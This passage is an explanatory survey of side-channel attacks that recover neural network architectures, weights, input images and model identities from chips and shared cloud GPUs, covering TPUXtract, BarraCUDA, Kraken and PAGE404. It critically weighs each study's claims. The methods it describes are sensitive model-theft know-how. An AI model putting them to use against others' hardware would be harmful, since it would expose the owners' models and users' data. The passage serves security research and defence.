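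| Pooling | 6 window sizes × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding × 2 kinds of pooling | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 unit counts × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

Two layers together already have more than 30 million combinations, which is why the researchers gave up on training a classifier in advance.

Making the templates for one layer took about 2.75 hours, or 1.8 seconds per option, and comparing them with the trace took another 15 minutes. At three hours per layer, recovering the shallowest network tested (28 layers) would take three and a half days, and the deepest (242 layers) about a month. A day is enough for only eight layers at this rate, although Kurian says in Nelson's news article *With ‘TPUXtract,’ Attackers Can Steal Orgs’ AI Models* that the team could recreate a network "within a day". An attacker could save time by trying likely options first and leaving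 unlikely ones, such as a second pooling layer in a row, until later.

The printed list cannot have produced all the results. Its filters range from 2 by 2 to 7 by 7, and its filter counts are all powers of two. Yet the researchers report perfect results for MobileNet V1, which has a layer of 1 by 1 filters after every depthwise layer, and for Inception V1, which has layers with 96 and 192 filters. They say that an attacker can add options, so presumably they added these, but they do not say how many they tried in the end or how they chose them. As with the lookup table for MalConv, the attack can find only the settings on its list. The printed list would miss 11 by 11 filters, for example, and every option an attacker adds makes each round longer.

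The equipment included a motorised table that moves a sensitive probe across the chip, a high-end oscilloscope, and a device that aligns the recordings as they arrive. Kurian and colleagues don't give the price, but Nelson puts it at "many thousands of dollars", which might deter a hobbyist but not a competitor.

### What the 99.91 percent measures

The 18 networks came from Google's public collection of models for the Edge TPU. Some classify images or detect objects, and others estimate body poses or divide a picture into regions. To score the attack, the researchers wrote each network as a sequence and counted the edits (changes, insertions and deletions) that would turn the recovered sequence into the true one. They divided this by the length of the true sequence:

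error rate = L(s′, s) / |s|

Here s is the true sequence, s′ is the recovered one, and L is the number of edits. The accuracy is 100 percent minus the error rate. For example, MobileNet V2 has 308 settings. The attack got one of them wrong, finding 963 units in a fully connected layer that has 965, so the accuracy for this network was about 99.7 percent. The 99.91 percent is the average over all 18 networks, 14 of which had no errors.

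The errors seem to be concentrated in networks with fully connected layers. Three of the four networks with such layers contained an error, compared with one of the other 14. This would make sense, because a layer with 963 units requires almost the same amount of computation as one with 965.

Kurian and colleagues report that an error in one layer did not affect the layers after it. But the only error they describe in detail is the one in MobileNet V2, and networks of this kind normally have their fully connected layer at the end, with little after it to affect. A wrong filter count near the beginning should be more harmful, since it would give all the later templates an input of the wrong size. The researchers suggest that an attacker could notice such an error from a drop in the correlation, then go back and try another option.

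The 99.91 percent score also assumes that the attacker correctly guesses every connection where branches of a network meet. Seventeen of the 18 networks have branches that meet in an addition or a concatenation, which joins two outputs end to end. An attacker can see from the trace that such an operation took place. One of its inputs comes from the layer just before it, but the other could come from any earlier layer. For additions, Kurian and colleagues propose setting the weights of one earlier layer at a time to zero and checking whether the addition's emissions become weaker. This worked on a small example, but a real attacker would have to tamper with the hidden network, which the researchers did not attempt. The method did not work for concatenations, whose emissions stayed the same.

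Some of the publicity gave a different impression. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, says the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". A reader could easily think this means the copy gives the same answer as the original 99.91 percent of the time. Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, says in the release that they recreated the functional model or a very close surrogate, but the paper reports no test of such a copy. Nelson writes that an attacker could recreate "a model in its entirety", although he explains further down that the weights would require other methods.

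As with MalConv, the attacker gets an untrained network. Recovering the trained weights from the chip's physical signals is a separate problem, which Qaiss and colleagues argue is harder than it looks.

### From a test board to a finished product

A development board is much easier to attack than a finished product. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink to get the probe close to the chip, configured the board to signal the start of each run, and could load any network they liked. A camera with a sealed case and locked software might allow none of this. Kurian suggests in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* that the attack would also be possible on phones, but that their compact design would make the emissions harder to measure.

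If the product does not accept other networks, the attacker needs a second device with the same chip to build the templates. NC State describes the attack this way, but in its experiments the known and unknown networks ran on the same setup. The Jetson Nano study also ran both on one device. Two copies of a chip differ slightly, and the probe's position also varies from one device to the next. Large differences between layers would probably still be visible, but it is much less certain that an attacker could tell 963 units from 965.

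Encrypting the stored network would not prevent the attack, because the chip still has to compute with the decrypted numbers. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the nonprofit Atlas Computing, told Gizmodo that AI hardware "performs inference in plaintext". Sencan concludes that anyone who puts a model on physically insecure hardware has to assume others can extract the model's architecture.

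Kurian and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability to Google, which had partly funded the work through a research grant. They thank six Google employees for feedback, and according to Gizmodo, they worked with the company to find out how exposed its chips were. Neither account mentions a fix from Google, though *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add protection to existing Edge TPUs.

Google's newer chips have a different design. According to the Google Coral news page, Google released the Coral NPU in October 2025 and launched a new development board in March 2026. Google Research's *Coral NPU* describes a processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. The TPUXtract results are therefore of little use for judging new Coral products, but they still matter for the Edge TPUs already built into devices.

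### Recovering the input images

The Edge TPU's emissions also carry information about the images it processes. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed input images for several architectures from electromagnetic traces of a Coral Edge TPU. They combined a profiled attack, in which the attacker first studies how the emissions vary with known data, with a generative neural network that produces the images.

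Other researchers had reconstructed images from an accelerator's power draw in 2018, but people can buy the Edge TPU in finished products. A generative network can fill gaps with plausible detail, so a sharp reconstruction does not prove that all the detail came from the trace. Even a rough reconstruction could do harm because, as Pankner and colleagues point out, such devices often process medical images and biometric data. That data belongs to the device's user or a patient, and it could leak without revealing anything about the company's own design.

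## Attempts to recover the weights by power analysis

The cache attacks and TPUXtract recover a network's architecture but not its trained weights. Researchers have recovered some trained weights from the signals a chip gives off, a few hundred to a few thousand at a time, mostly from the first one or two layers. As far as Qaiss and colleagues know, nobody has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a device such as a camera or drone.

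### Testing guesses against a running sum

Most of these attempts use correlation power analysis, which tests guesses for a secret number by how well each one predicts the measured power or emission. The method takes advantage of the fact that a chip cannot compute a long weighted sum in one step. It builds the sum up piece by piece:

z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here x(i) is an input, w(i) is the weight that multiplies it, and z(i) is the sum so far. An attacker who knows the input and the sum so far has only w(i) left to guess. A 16-bit weight has at most 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values, whereas the nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter together have 2<sup>144</sup> possible combinations, which is too many to try.

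The new sum's binary digits affect how much power the chip draws. When the chip puts a number on wires that were all at zero, the power rises with the number of ones in that number, called its Hamming weight. When a new number overwrites an old one in a register, a small store inside the chip, the power rises with the number of bits that flip, called the Hamming distance.

Suppose an attacker already knows that the first weight in a sum is 1 and has narrowed the second down to 3, 5 or 6. The attacker runs the network five times with known inputs, works out the new sum for each guess and counts the ones in its binary form. The measurements in the last column are invented and include a little noise.

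| Sum so far | Second input | If the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 6 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7 = 111, three ones | 9 = 1001, two | 10 = 1010, two | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 = 1010, two | 16 = 10000, one | 19 = 10011, three | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 = 101, two | 7 = 111, three | 8 = 1000, one | 4.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 = 1001, two | 15 = 1111, four | 18 = 10010, two | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 = 1001, two | 13 = 1101, three | 15 = 1111, four | 5.0 |
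| Correlation with the signal | | −0.19 | 0.99 | −0.21 | |

The counts for 5 rise and fall with the signal, so the attacker keeps 5, uses it to compute the next running sum, and goes on to the third weight. After recovering a layer's weights, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. A wrong weight can therefore spoil the recovery of later ones.

In the fourth run, the guesses 3 and 6 give the same predicted count. Doubling a number only shifts its binary digits one place to the left, so the two guesses can't be told apart when the sum so far is zero, as it always is for the first weight in a sum. Qaiss and colleagues found a similar ambiguity for the first weight in real networks, whose weights are mostly fractions.

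Real attacks have many more candidates and much more noise. A common 16-bit number format has 35,330 values between −5 and 5, the range that contains most trained weights. Everything else the chip is doing also obscures the signal from one weight, so the attacker may need millions of traces instead of five.

### Weights from a microcontroller

In *CSI NN*, the conference version of their 2018 paper, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) attacked networks on two microcontrollers, simple chips that carry out one operation after another. They opened the chip packages, fed in random inputs and recorded the electromagnetic emissions. Their attacker does not know the architecture beforehand but can work out much of it from these recordings. For example, the attacker can tell a ReLU, which took about 6 microseconds, from softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities and took about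 814.

To find a weight, they correlated the emissions with the product of the weight and a known input. They tested values up to 5 in steps of 0.01, determined the sign separately, and used about 1,000 traces for each weight. In one case, the method returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. They counted this as a success and argued that weights can be easier to attack than cryptographic keys, because an attacker needs the exact key but can still use a slightly wrong weight. They also expected the effort to grow only in proportion to the size of the network.

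The paper shows the correlations for individual weights and presents the method as a way to recover whole networks, with experiments on networks with up to three hidden layers. Qaiss and colleagues, however, later counted it among the attacks that recovered only a small number of weights from small models. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, also list it as an incomplete extraction of weights and biases. They cite a 2022 study that found problems with biases, ReLU and errors that carry over from one weight to the next.

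### BarraCUDA and the graphics processor

Graphics processors are harder to attack because they run many calculations at once, and the timing of those calculations can vary between traces. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a graphics processor through its physical emissions. They had already told 15 architectures apart on the NVIDIA Jetson Nano, and in *BarraCUDA* they attacked both that board and its successor, the Jetson Orin Nano. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

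The attacker knows the architecture and has a second, identical device to practise on. The attacker first has to find out in what order NVIDIA's software adds up the products, because the running sums depend on it. Next, the attacker changes one weight at a time on the practice device to see which part of the trace it affects. After these two steps, the attacker can begin the correlation analysis of the hidden network.

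The target was a variant of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, with random weights instead of trained ones. Horvath and colleagues report that they recovered 9,564 weights and biases from its first two convolutional layers on the Jetson Nano. They needed up to 20 million traces, though Mohammadi and colleagues give the figure as about 15 million, collected over ten days. Testing the candidate values then took six minutes per weight. At that rate, one processor would need 40 days for 9,564 weights and more than 11 years for a million, although an attacker could divide the work among many processors.

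On the newer board, the network used 8-bit integers, so each weight had only 256 possible values, but the attack recovered just 316 weights, all from the first layer. The chip multiplies four weights by their inputs and adds the products in one step, so the attacker normally has to guess four weights together, with 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) combinations. In the first layer, the attacker could guess one weight at a time because the input had only one channel. An attacker who controls a layer's inputs can also isolate one weight by setting the other three inputs to zero, but the inputs to deeper layers come from earlier layers and are much harder to control.

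BarraCUDA also used the true values of all earlier weights to find each new one, so no error could carry over. A real attacker would not have those values. Qaiss and colleagues did the same when they reproduced the Jetson Nano experiment in simulation, yet they got only 86 percent of the first layer's weights and 76 percent of the second layer's exactly right, which they call consistent with BarraCUDA's results. Their version had 864 weights in the first layer and 288 in the second, far fewer than the 9,564 parameters in the original paper. The figure of 9,564 is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker without the true weights could recover.

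### Kraken and language models

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each trace than BarraCUDA. NVIDIA graphics processors run calculations in groups of 32, and many calculations in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. BarraCUDA predicted the emission from one calculation and treated the rest as noise, whereas Kraken adds up the predictions for all the results that depend on that weight. A filter reuses each weight as it moves across the image, so Kraken also combines several moments from the same trace.

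With a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The attacker had to choose the inputs and set three of every four to zero. When three statistical moments were combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first after 10,000 traces. It is less clear how much Kraken reduces the average number of traces needed, because the paper gives its average as both 100,000 and 300,000. It compares this with millions for BarraCUDA, but BarraCUDA's own average for 8-bit weights on the same board was 300,000. Kraken did have a harder target, because it attacked the tensor cores, the specialised matrix units that larger networks use, and the chip ran at a higher clock speed.

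In the second experiment, Horvath and colleagues replaced the probe with an antenna, which they placed behind glass a metre from an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They looked for one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer, assuming that they already knew the seven weights before it. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The experiment shows that information about weights can be detected at that distance, but the researchers say the attack is not yet practical.

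Convenient inputs are also harder to choose for a language model. The attacker picks the words, but the model replaces each word or part of a word with a fixed list of numbers before the first matrix multiplication, so the attacker cannot simply set three of every four numbers to zero. An attacker who doesn't know the neighbouring weights may then have to test up to 2<sup>44</sup> combinations, about 18 trillion, for a single weight.

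### An adapter is a smaller target

An attacker does not always need all the weights. Many developers start with an open model and adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a small adapter to some of them. Each adapter is the product of two much thinner matrices. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, while an adapter made from a 2,048 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 2,048 matrix has 32,768, less than 1 percent as many.

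Horvath and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker first identify the open model, download its weights, and then recover only the adapter. This makes fingerprinting more valuable, since an attacker who recognises the base model can download almost all of the weights.

However, they did not extract an adapter. Their three target weights belonged to the public model. An adapter's 32,768 weights are still more than a hundred times the 288 they recovered under much easier conditions. Developers can also merge an adapter into the original matrix before releasing a product. All 4.2 million numbers may then differ slightly from the public ones, and the attacker would have to work out the adapter from them.

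### Why a network is harder than a cipher

Qaiss and colleagues tested how well correlation power analysis could recover weights under perfect conditions. They simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and reads the exact number of set or flipped bits at every step, without noise. They also used trained networks and tried to recover every layer. Three of the eight authors also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken, so the study is partly a reassessment of their own method.

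| Target | Layers | Secret numbers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image-recognition network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | about 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The last column gives the number of traces needed to recover the exact key of the cipher, but for the networks it gives only the number at which the copy became as accurate as the original. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all the weights of the smallest network exactly.

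A network's depth seems to affect how hard its weights are to recover more than its size does. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and it was the one they could not fully recover. Within VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. In deep networks, the effort therefore does not grow in proportion to the network's size, contrary to what Batina and colleagues expected. The attempt on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing time.

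One cause is that the data vary less in deeper layers. A cipher scrambles its data, so even similar inputs quickly lead to very different values. An image classifier, however, has to give thousands of different pictures of cats the same label, so it gradually discards the differences between them. ReLU also sets many values to zero. Correlation power analysis needs varied data to separate two guesses for a weight, because repeating a trace with the same input and the same partial sum only helps average out noise.

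Networks with random weights are a misleading test of this attack. In the simulation, the values they computed either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, and with 10,000 traces the attacker got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. In the trained network, the attacker could recover weights in much deeper layers, especially when using real pictures as inputs instead of random pixels. Choosing, for each weight, the position in the picture where its input varied most also helped. With 40,000 traces, this choice let the attacker recover VGG-11, which was not possible with a fixed position.

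Rounding is the other cause. Computers usually store fractions with a fixed number of significant digits. If a calculator keeps only three, then 512 + 0.31 and 512 + 0.32 both come out as 512, so no one can tell from the result alone which number was added.

The same happens with 16-bit fractions. Near 0.3, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart, but a running sum between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. If the input is 1, replacing a weight near 0.3 with its neighbour would therefore change the stored sum in only about one trace in 32. Sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so later weights are harder to distinguish. Qaiss and colleagues found that the correct weight and its closest rival gave the same sum in about a quarter of cases for the first weight, half for the second, and nearly all for weights late in a long sum.

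The two causes make each other worse. Without noise, a single trace for which two guesses predict different signals is enough to rule out the wrong one. But if the inputs to a deep layer take only a few distinct values, there may be no such trace. Counting flipped bits works better than counting set bits because it is less likely to give the same result for two neighbouring weights.

In the simulation, even a small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the 8-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. Doubling the noise raised it to about 400,000, and after another doubling, 800,000 traces were not enough. To estimate a realistic level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted the noise until their simulation matched BarraCUDA's results. This level was more than fifty times higher than the one at which 800,000 traces were not enough.

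At that level, they simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 and let errors carry over, as happens in a real attack. With 12.24 million traces, the attacker recovered exactly 34 percent of the first layer's 864 weights without error, and less than 2 percent of the second layer's. Recovering even the whole first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces.

This estimate depends on one set of physical measurements, and a better attack could improve on it. The simulation used one moment in the trace for each weight, while Kraken combines several. Qaiss and colleagues also did not test whole-number weights, which are common in small devices and may be easier to recover because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. However, they expect full recovery to fail even if the noise is much lower than they estimated. The growth with depth appears even without noise, so better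 probes alone are unlikely to solve it.

### Approximate and partial copies

Batina and colleagues' argument that small errors do little harm has held up better than their view of how much effort the attack takes. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the 8-layer network had many slightly wrong weights but matched the original's accuracy of about 84 percent. Rounding makes the exact weight hard to find, but it also makes an error in the weight matter less. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 percent of the running sums matched the originals again within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors by replacing negative numbers, including slightly wrong ones, with zero.

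A reversed sign does more damage. If all the inputs to a filter are positive, changing the sign of all its weights changes the sign of every sum but leaves the other bits the same. The predicted number of ones then shifts by one in every trace, and a constant shift does not affect correlation. In the last layer, this can make the copy get one class consistently wrong. An attacker can notice this with a few labelled pictures and change the signs back.

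Attackers can also use the approximate copy to develop adversarial examples, which they then try on the original. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Without noise, the copy from 5,000 traces worked as well for developing these examples as the original network.

An attacker who can't recover the deeper layers can still use the first ones. The attacker can tell where the recovery starts to fail, because the best guess there no longer stands out clearly from the others, and can keep the layers before that point and train the rest on labelled pictures. In the noise-free simulations, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the less training data the copy needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made on these copies also fooled the original more often than those made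 on a copy trained from scratch.

A real attack on a graphics processor would not yet provide these benefits, because a partial copy needs at least the first few layers. At the estimated noise level, the attacker recovers only a third of the first layer exactly.

### Combining a side channel with queries

Coqueret and colleagues need the side channel only to detect whether a ReLU unit is on or off for a given input. They work out the weights from the inputs at which the unit switches, which avoids testing every possible value of every weight.

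A unit switches where its weighted sum, including the bias, is zero. Suppose a unit with two inputs switches at (2, 0) and at (0, 4). Its weights must then be in the ratio 2 to 1, with a bias of −4 on the same scale, because 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 − 4 and 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 − 4 are both zero. The scale does not matter, since the next layer can compensate for it. A unit with more inputs requires more switching points, but the attacker still only has to solve linear equations.

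Earlier attacks used queries alone to find the inputs at which a unit switches on or off. Most needed detailed numerical outputs, and those that needed only the network's final decision, called a hard label, were limited to fully connected networks. Coqueret and colleagues start with one input that turns the unit on and one that leaves it off. They test the input halfway between them, keep the half that contains the switching point, and repeat until the two ends almost meet. Their attacker has physical access to the device and knows the architecture, but needs no practice device or training data.

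They applied the method to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Fidelity is the share of test images for which the copy and the original predicted the same class. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that the original also misclassified.

| Network | Weights and biases | Queries | Fidelity | Adversarial examples that transferred |
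|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, five layers | 935,370 | about 77 million | 97.2% | 90–99% |
| Fully connected, four layers | 1,721,802 | about 67 million | 93.2% | 90–98% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | about 400,000 | 88.4% | 97–99% |

The ranges cover three ways of making adversarial examples. (The paper's abstract gives transfer rates of 95.8 and 96.7 percent, which do not match its detailed results.) For comparison, a copy of the MobileNet trained on the outputs for the same queries reached a fidelity of only 21.1 percent. This baseline is weak because the queries were random inputs rather than pictures.

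The last layer caused most of the remaining disagreement between the copy and the original. It has no ReLU and therefore no switching points, so Coqueret and colleagues had to train it on the original's outputs. When they used the original's last layer in the copied MobileNet instead, fidelity rose to 99.56 percent.

The 1.7 million parameters are far more than any of the correlation attacks above recovered from a real chip, but Coqueret and colleagues assumed an error-free side channel. In their measurements on a microcontroller, one trace gave the right answer 85.9 percent of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 such answers, and the chance that all 40 are right is about 0.2 percent. Repeating each measurement 13 times and taking the majority would make about 96 percent of the points correct, but the MobileNet would then need about 5 million traces and the largest network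 almost 900 million. The attacker would also have to deal with the remaining wrong points, and Coqueret and colleagues have not yet tested a way to do that.

Their microcontroller processes one unit after another, so the researchers can see each ReLU separately in the trace. A graphics processor or a TPU handles many units at once, and adapting the method to such chips is still an open problem.

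## Identifying models on shared cloud hardware

Recognising a known model takes much less information than recovering its weights, and an attacker can do it from a rented share of a graphics processor (GPU), without any measuring equipment. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identified which of 20 open language models a co-tenant was running on an NVIDIA Grace Hopper machine, with about 94 percent accuracy. The two tenants had separate GPU partitions, which NVIDIA designed to isolate customers from each other. This method, called fingerprinting, requires the attacker to have recorded every candidate model beforehand.

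### From taking turns to separate partitions

Programs on an NVIDIA GPU normally take turns, and each gets the whole chip for a short time slice. Wei, Zhang and colleagues exploited this in *Leaky DNN* (2020). As Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attack, the attackers ran several small programs that slowed the victim's program, so they could take more measurements per layer. NVIDIA's profiling tool recorded the delays from switching between programs, and a neural network trained on such recordings identified the type of each layer. The attackers corrected errors using knowledge of how networks are usually built, and reconstructed two well-known image-recognition networks, ZFNet and VGG16.

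Newer GPUs often restrict profiling data to administrators, as Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) note in *Energon*. Even without that data, programs that take turns on a GPU leak information through their timing. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran an empty loop on the GPU and timed how long other programs interrupted it. From these interruptions, they identified which of 20 networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94 percent. (F1 is an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false identifications.) The score fell to 50 percent in the worst case when the number of other programs on the GPU varied a lot.

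With Multi-Instance GPU, users run on separate partitions of a GPU instead of taking turns on it. NVIDIA says it can divide one GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own processors, part of the cache and path to memory. Cloud providers can rent the instances to different customers, and NVIDIA promises that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

### What tenants on a Grace Hopper machine still share

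The Grace Hopper superchip (GH200) combines a 72-core main processor and a GPU in one module. Each has its own memory, but the GPU can also read the main processor's memory directly. This is slower, so the machine moves frequently used data into the GPU's memory. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each 2 MB region of the main processor's memory. After 256 reads, the hardware notifies the driver, the software that controls the GPU. The driver then moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last into the GPU's memory.

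Each tenant on such a machine gets a GPU partition and a container, which separate its programs from those of other tenants, but all the containers use the same driver. NVIDIA sells virtual GPU software that gives each tenant a separate driver, but the software does not support Arm processors like the one in the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the partitions also share the counters. Tenants compete for these counters because there are only 256, enough to cover 512 MB at a time.

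The counters give the attacker one signal of another program's memory reads. There are eight sets of 32 counters, and a page's address determines which set it uses, much as in the processor cache used to infer MalConv's design. The attacker reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, waits, and then reads it enough times to bring the total to 256. If the page moves, its counter was not disturbed. If the page stays where it is, another program has probably read memory that belongs to the same set, taking over the counter and restarting the count.

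The other signal comes from the driver, which handles each move in several sequential stages. A move may have to wait while the driver handles another tenant's memory or until another operation releases a lock it needs. The attacker measures this delay by reading the page repeatedly and counting the reads until the page moves. This takes 20 to 30 reads on an idle machine, and more when a co-tenant keeps the driver busy. The attacker uses a new page for each measurement, because a moved page is no longer useful, and collects thousands of measurements per second. Programs use the driver when they start, allocate memory and shut down, and the pattern of these operations differs between programs.

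### Twenty small models

Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained standard classifiers on recordings of known programs and tested them on held-out recordings. For the delay signal, they made 100 recordings of each program.

| What the attacker identifies | Signal | Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPU computations | Counters | 10 | 94% |
| GPU sample programs | Delays | 25 | 94% |
| Programs on the main processor | Delays | 25 | 89% |
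| Language models, same machine | Delays | 20 | up to 94% |
| Language models, another company's machine | Delays | 20 | 72% |

The ten computations in the first row were standard test routines such as matrix multiplication, not complete networks. The researchers had to modify these routines to keep their data in the main processor's memory, because the unmodified versions would not have used the counters. A network that fits in the GPU's memory would probably leave little trace in this signal, so the delays matter more for identifying models.

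The third row shows that a tenant can be exposed without using the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the attacker's slowdown to a lock on a program's memory map. But the lock they describe delays a program's moves only when that same program is changing its memory, so it does not explain how a different tenant's program slows down the attacker.

The 20 language models included Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and several older models such as DistilGPT2. Anyone can download all of them, and the largest had about 3 billion weights. Five classifiers scored between 92 and 94 percent at identifying which model was running, whereas guessing would have scored 5 percent.

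For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the classifier on CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a GH200 from the cloud company Lambda with different driver and software versions. An attacker who can rent an identical machine from the victim's own provider should do better than 72 percent. But this classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so the attacker has to be recording when the application starts. A service that loads its model once and runs for weeks gives the attacker few chances to do this.

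The delays can also be unstable. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues used them to send messages between two cooperating programs, only about half of the runs succeeded, because contention was hard to control.

### Estimating the length of a prompt and its reply

An attacker who has identified the model can also estimate how much text it handles. A language model reads the whole prompt in one pass but writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so long replies take longer. Nazaraliyev and colleagues ran 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B and looked in the delays for the pattern that marks the program shutting down. They used the pattern's position to estimate the number of tokens, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

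They describe this as estimating prompt length, but the figure covers the prompt and the reply together, and the reply accounts for most of the variation. The prompts ranged from 8 to 18 tokens and the replies from 9 to 128. "What is 2+2?", with an instruction to answer in a single digit, took 1.3 seconds, while completing "The quick brown fox" took 39 seconds.

That is about a third of a second per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about a second and a half. On a faster server, the same timing error would be a larger error in tokens. The test recordings also came from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, and the victim handled one prompt at a time. A service that keeps the model running between prompts would not produce the shutdown pattern after each reply, so the attacker would need another way to tell where a reply ends.

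### NVIDIA's reply

Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which acknowledged them but said it did not consider them a security issue. NVIDIA said that the leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the GH200's two processors. The researchers answer that their attack does not need a shared NVLink, and that tenants on machines with several GH200s can still delay one another through the driver.

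NVIDIA is right that the demonstrated leaks are coarse. They reveal no weights, text or unknown architecture, and the conference's reviewers also wrote that stronger attacks, such as recovering a model's inputs or outputs, would have improved the paper. NVIDIA's second reason is less convincing, because it advertises Multi-Instance GPU to cloud providers for serving several customers on one GPU. NVIDIA may mean that customers who don't trust each other should not share a GH200, in which case the attack would have no victims. The risk depends heavily on how often providers divide a GH200 this way, which the experiments don't show because the researchers had the machines to themselves.

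### Other leaks between partitions

Like the GH200, the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, leaks information between partitions, even though each partition has its own part of the cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, identified language models across H100 partitions using memory barriers, which make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it begins later ones. Each time a program starts a computation on the GPU, it triggers a barrier that slows certain reads in the other partitions by about 0.7 percent. A language model starts thousands of small computations to produce one reply, and their timing depends on the model.

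Gu and colleagues also tested 20 open models and identified them with an F1 score of 94 percent. They recorded for only three seconds while the model was running, so an attacker does not have to wait for the application to restart. For one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, they determined the exact number of tokens in replies of 30 to 100 tokens with 97 percent accuracy. This also required the victim to handle one prompt at a time. If it handled several at once, an attacker could see the reply lengths but not match them to prompts. They consider single prompts realistic for GPU partitions, because services with many users group their prompts and are more likely to need whole GPUs.

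NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo on this work and told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly, which should weaken the signal. On the older A100 and A30, starting a computation does not trigger a barrier, so the identification attack fails there. But according to Gu and colleagues, partitions on those GPUs shared a cache for memory addresses, which let an attacker recognise image networks while they were loading. NVIDIA says it fixed this in the generation that includes the H100.

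Other shared parts of the GPU leak as well. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports channels through the GPU's video hardware and changes in its memory frequency. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite *MIGraine* (2026), an attack that works even when each partition is a separate virtual GPU. Extending virtual GPU software to the GH200 might therefore not be enough to stop the leaks.

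Renting a whole GPU removes the shared partitions, but two GPUs in one server may still share a memory controller. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), Song, Cao and colleagues timed reads from one GPU to estimate the length of replies from a language model on another. If the model's refusals were shorter than its other replies, they could also detect refusals with up to 95.5 percent accuracy. The attack did not identify the model. It needed a victim that continually sent data to the main processor's memory, and it failed on a production system whose transfers came in short bursts.

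### Power and temperature readings

Chaudhuri and colleagues tried to infer parts of a model's architecture from the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's monitoring tools show to ordinary users. They targeted transformers, whose main settings include the number of layers and attention heads. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer, each of which relates the words of a text to one another differently.

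In a small translation model, power use rose in steps. The model's first half, the encoder, processed the sentence all at once and used about 6 watts. The second half, the decoder, used up to 20 watts as it produced the translation word by word, because each new word lengthened the sequence it had to process. Models with more layers used more power and produced more steps. A convolutional network tested for comparison used a steady 27.5 watts.

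The readings arrived only seven times a second, so for the main tests the researchers ran each model repeatedly for two minutes on an NVIDIA A40 data-centre GPU. They built nine transformers with different combinations of layers and heads. A classifier always identified the number of heads correctly. It also always identified the number of layers correctly, except in models with 16 heads, where it was right 96 percent of the time.

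The classifier chose among combinations it had seen in training rather than reconstructing an architecture. It would have assigned a transformer with 40 layers and 20 heads to one of the nine known designs. This is even clearer in the tests on public models. The four models in Google's T5 family have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so finding the number of heads is the same as naming the model. The family itself was identified correctly 89 percent of the time on average, from four families with eight language models in total.

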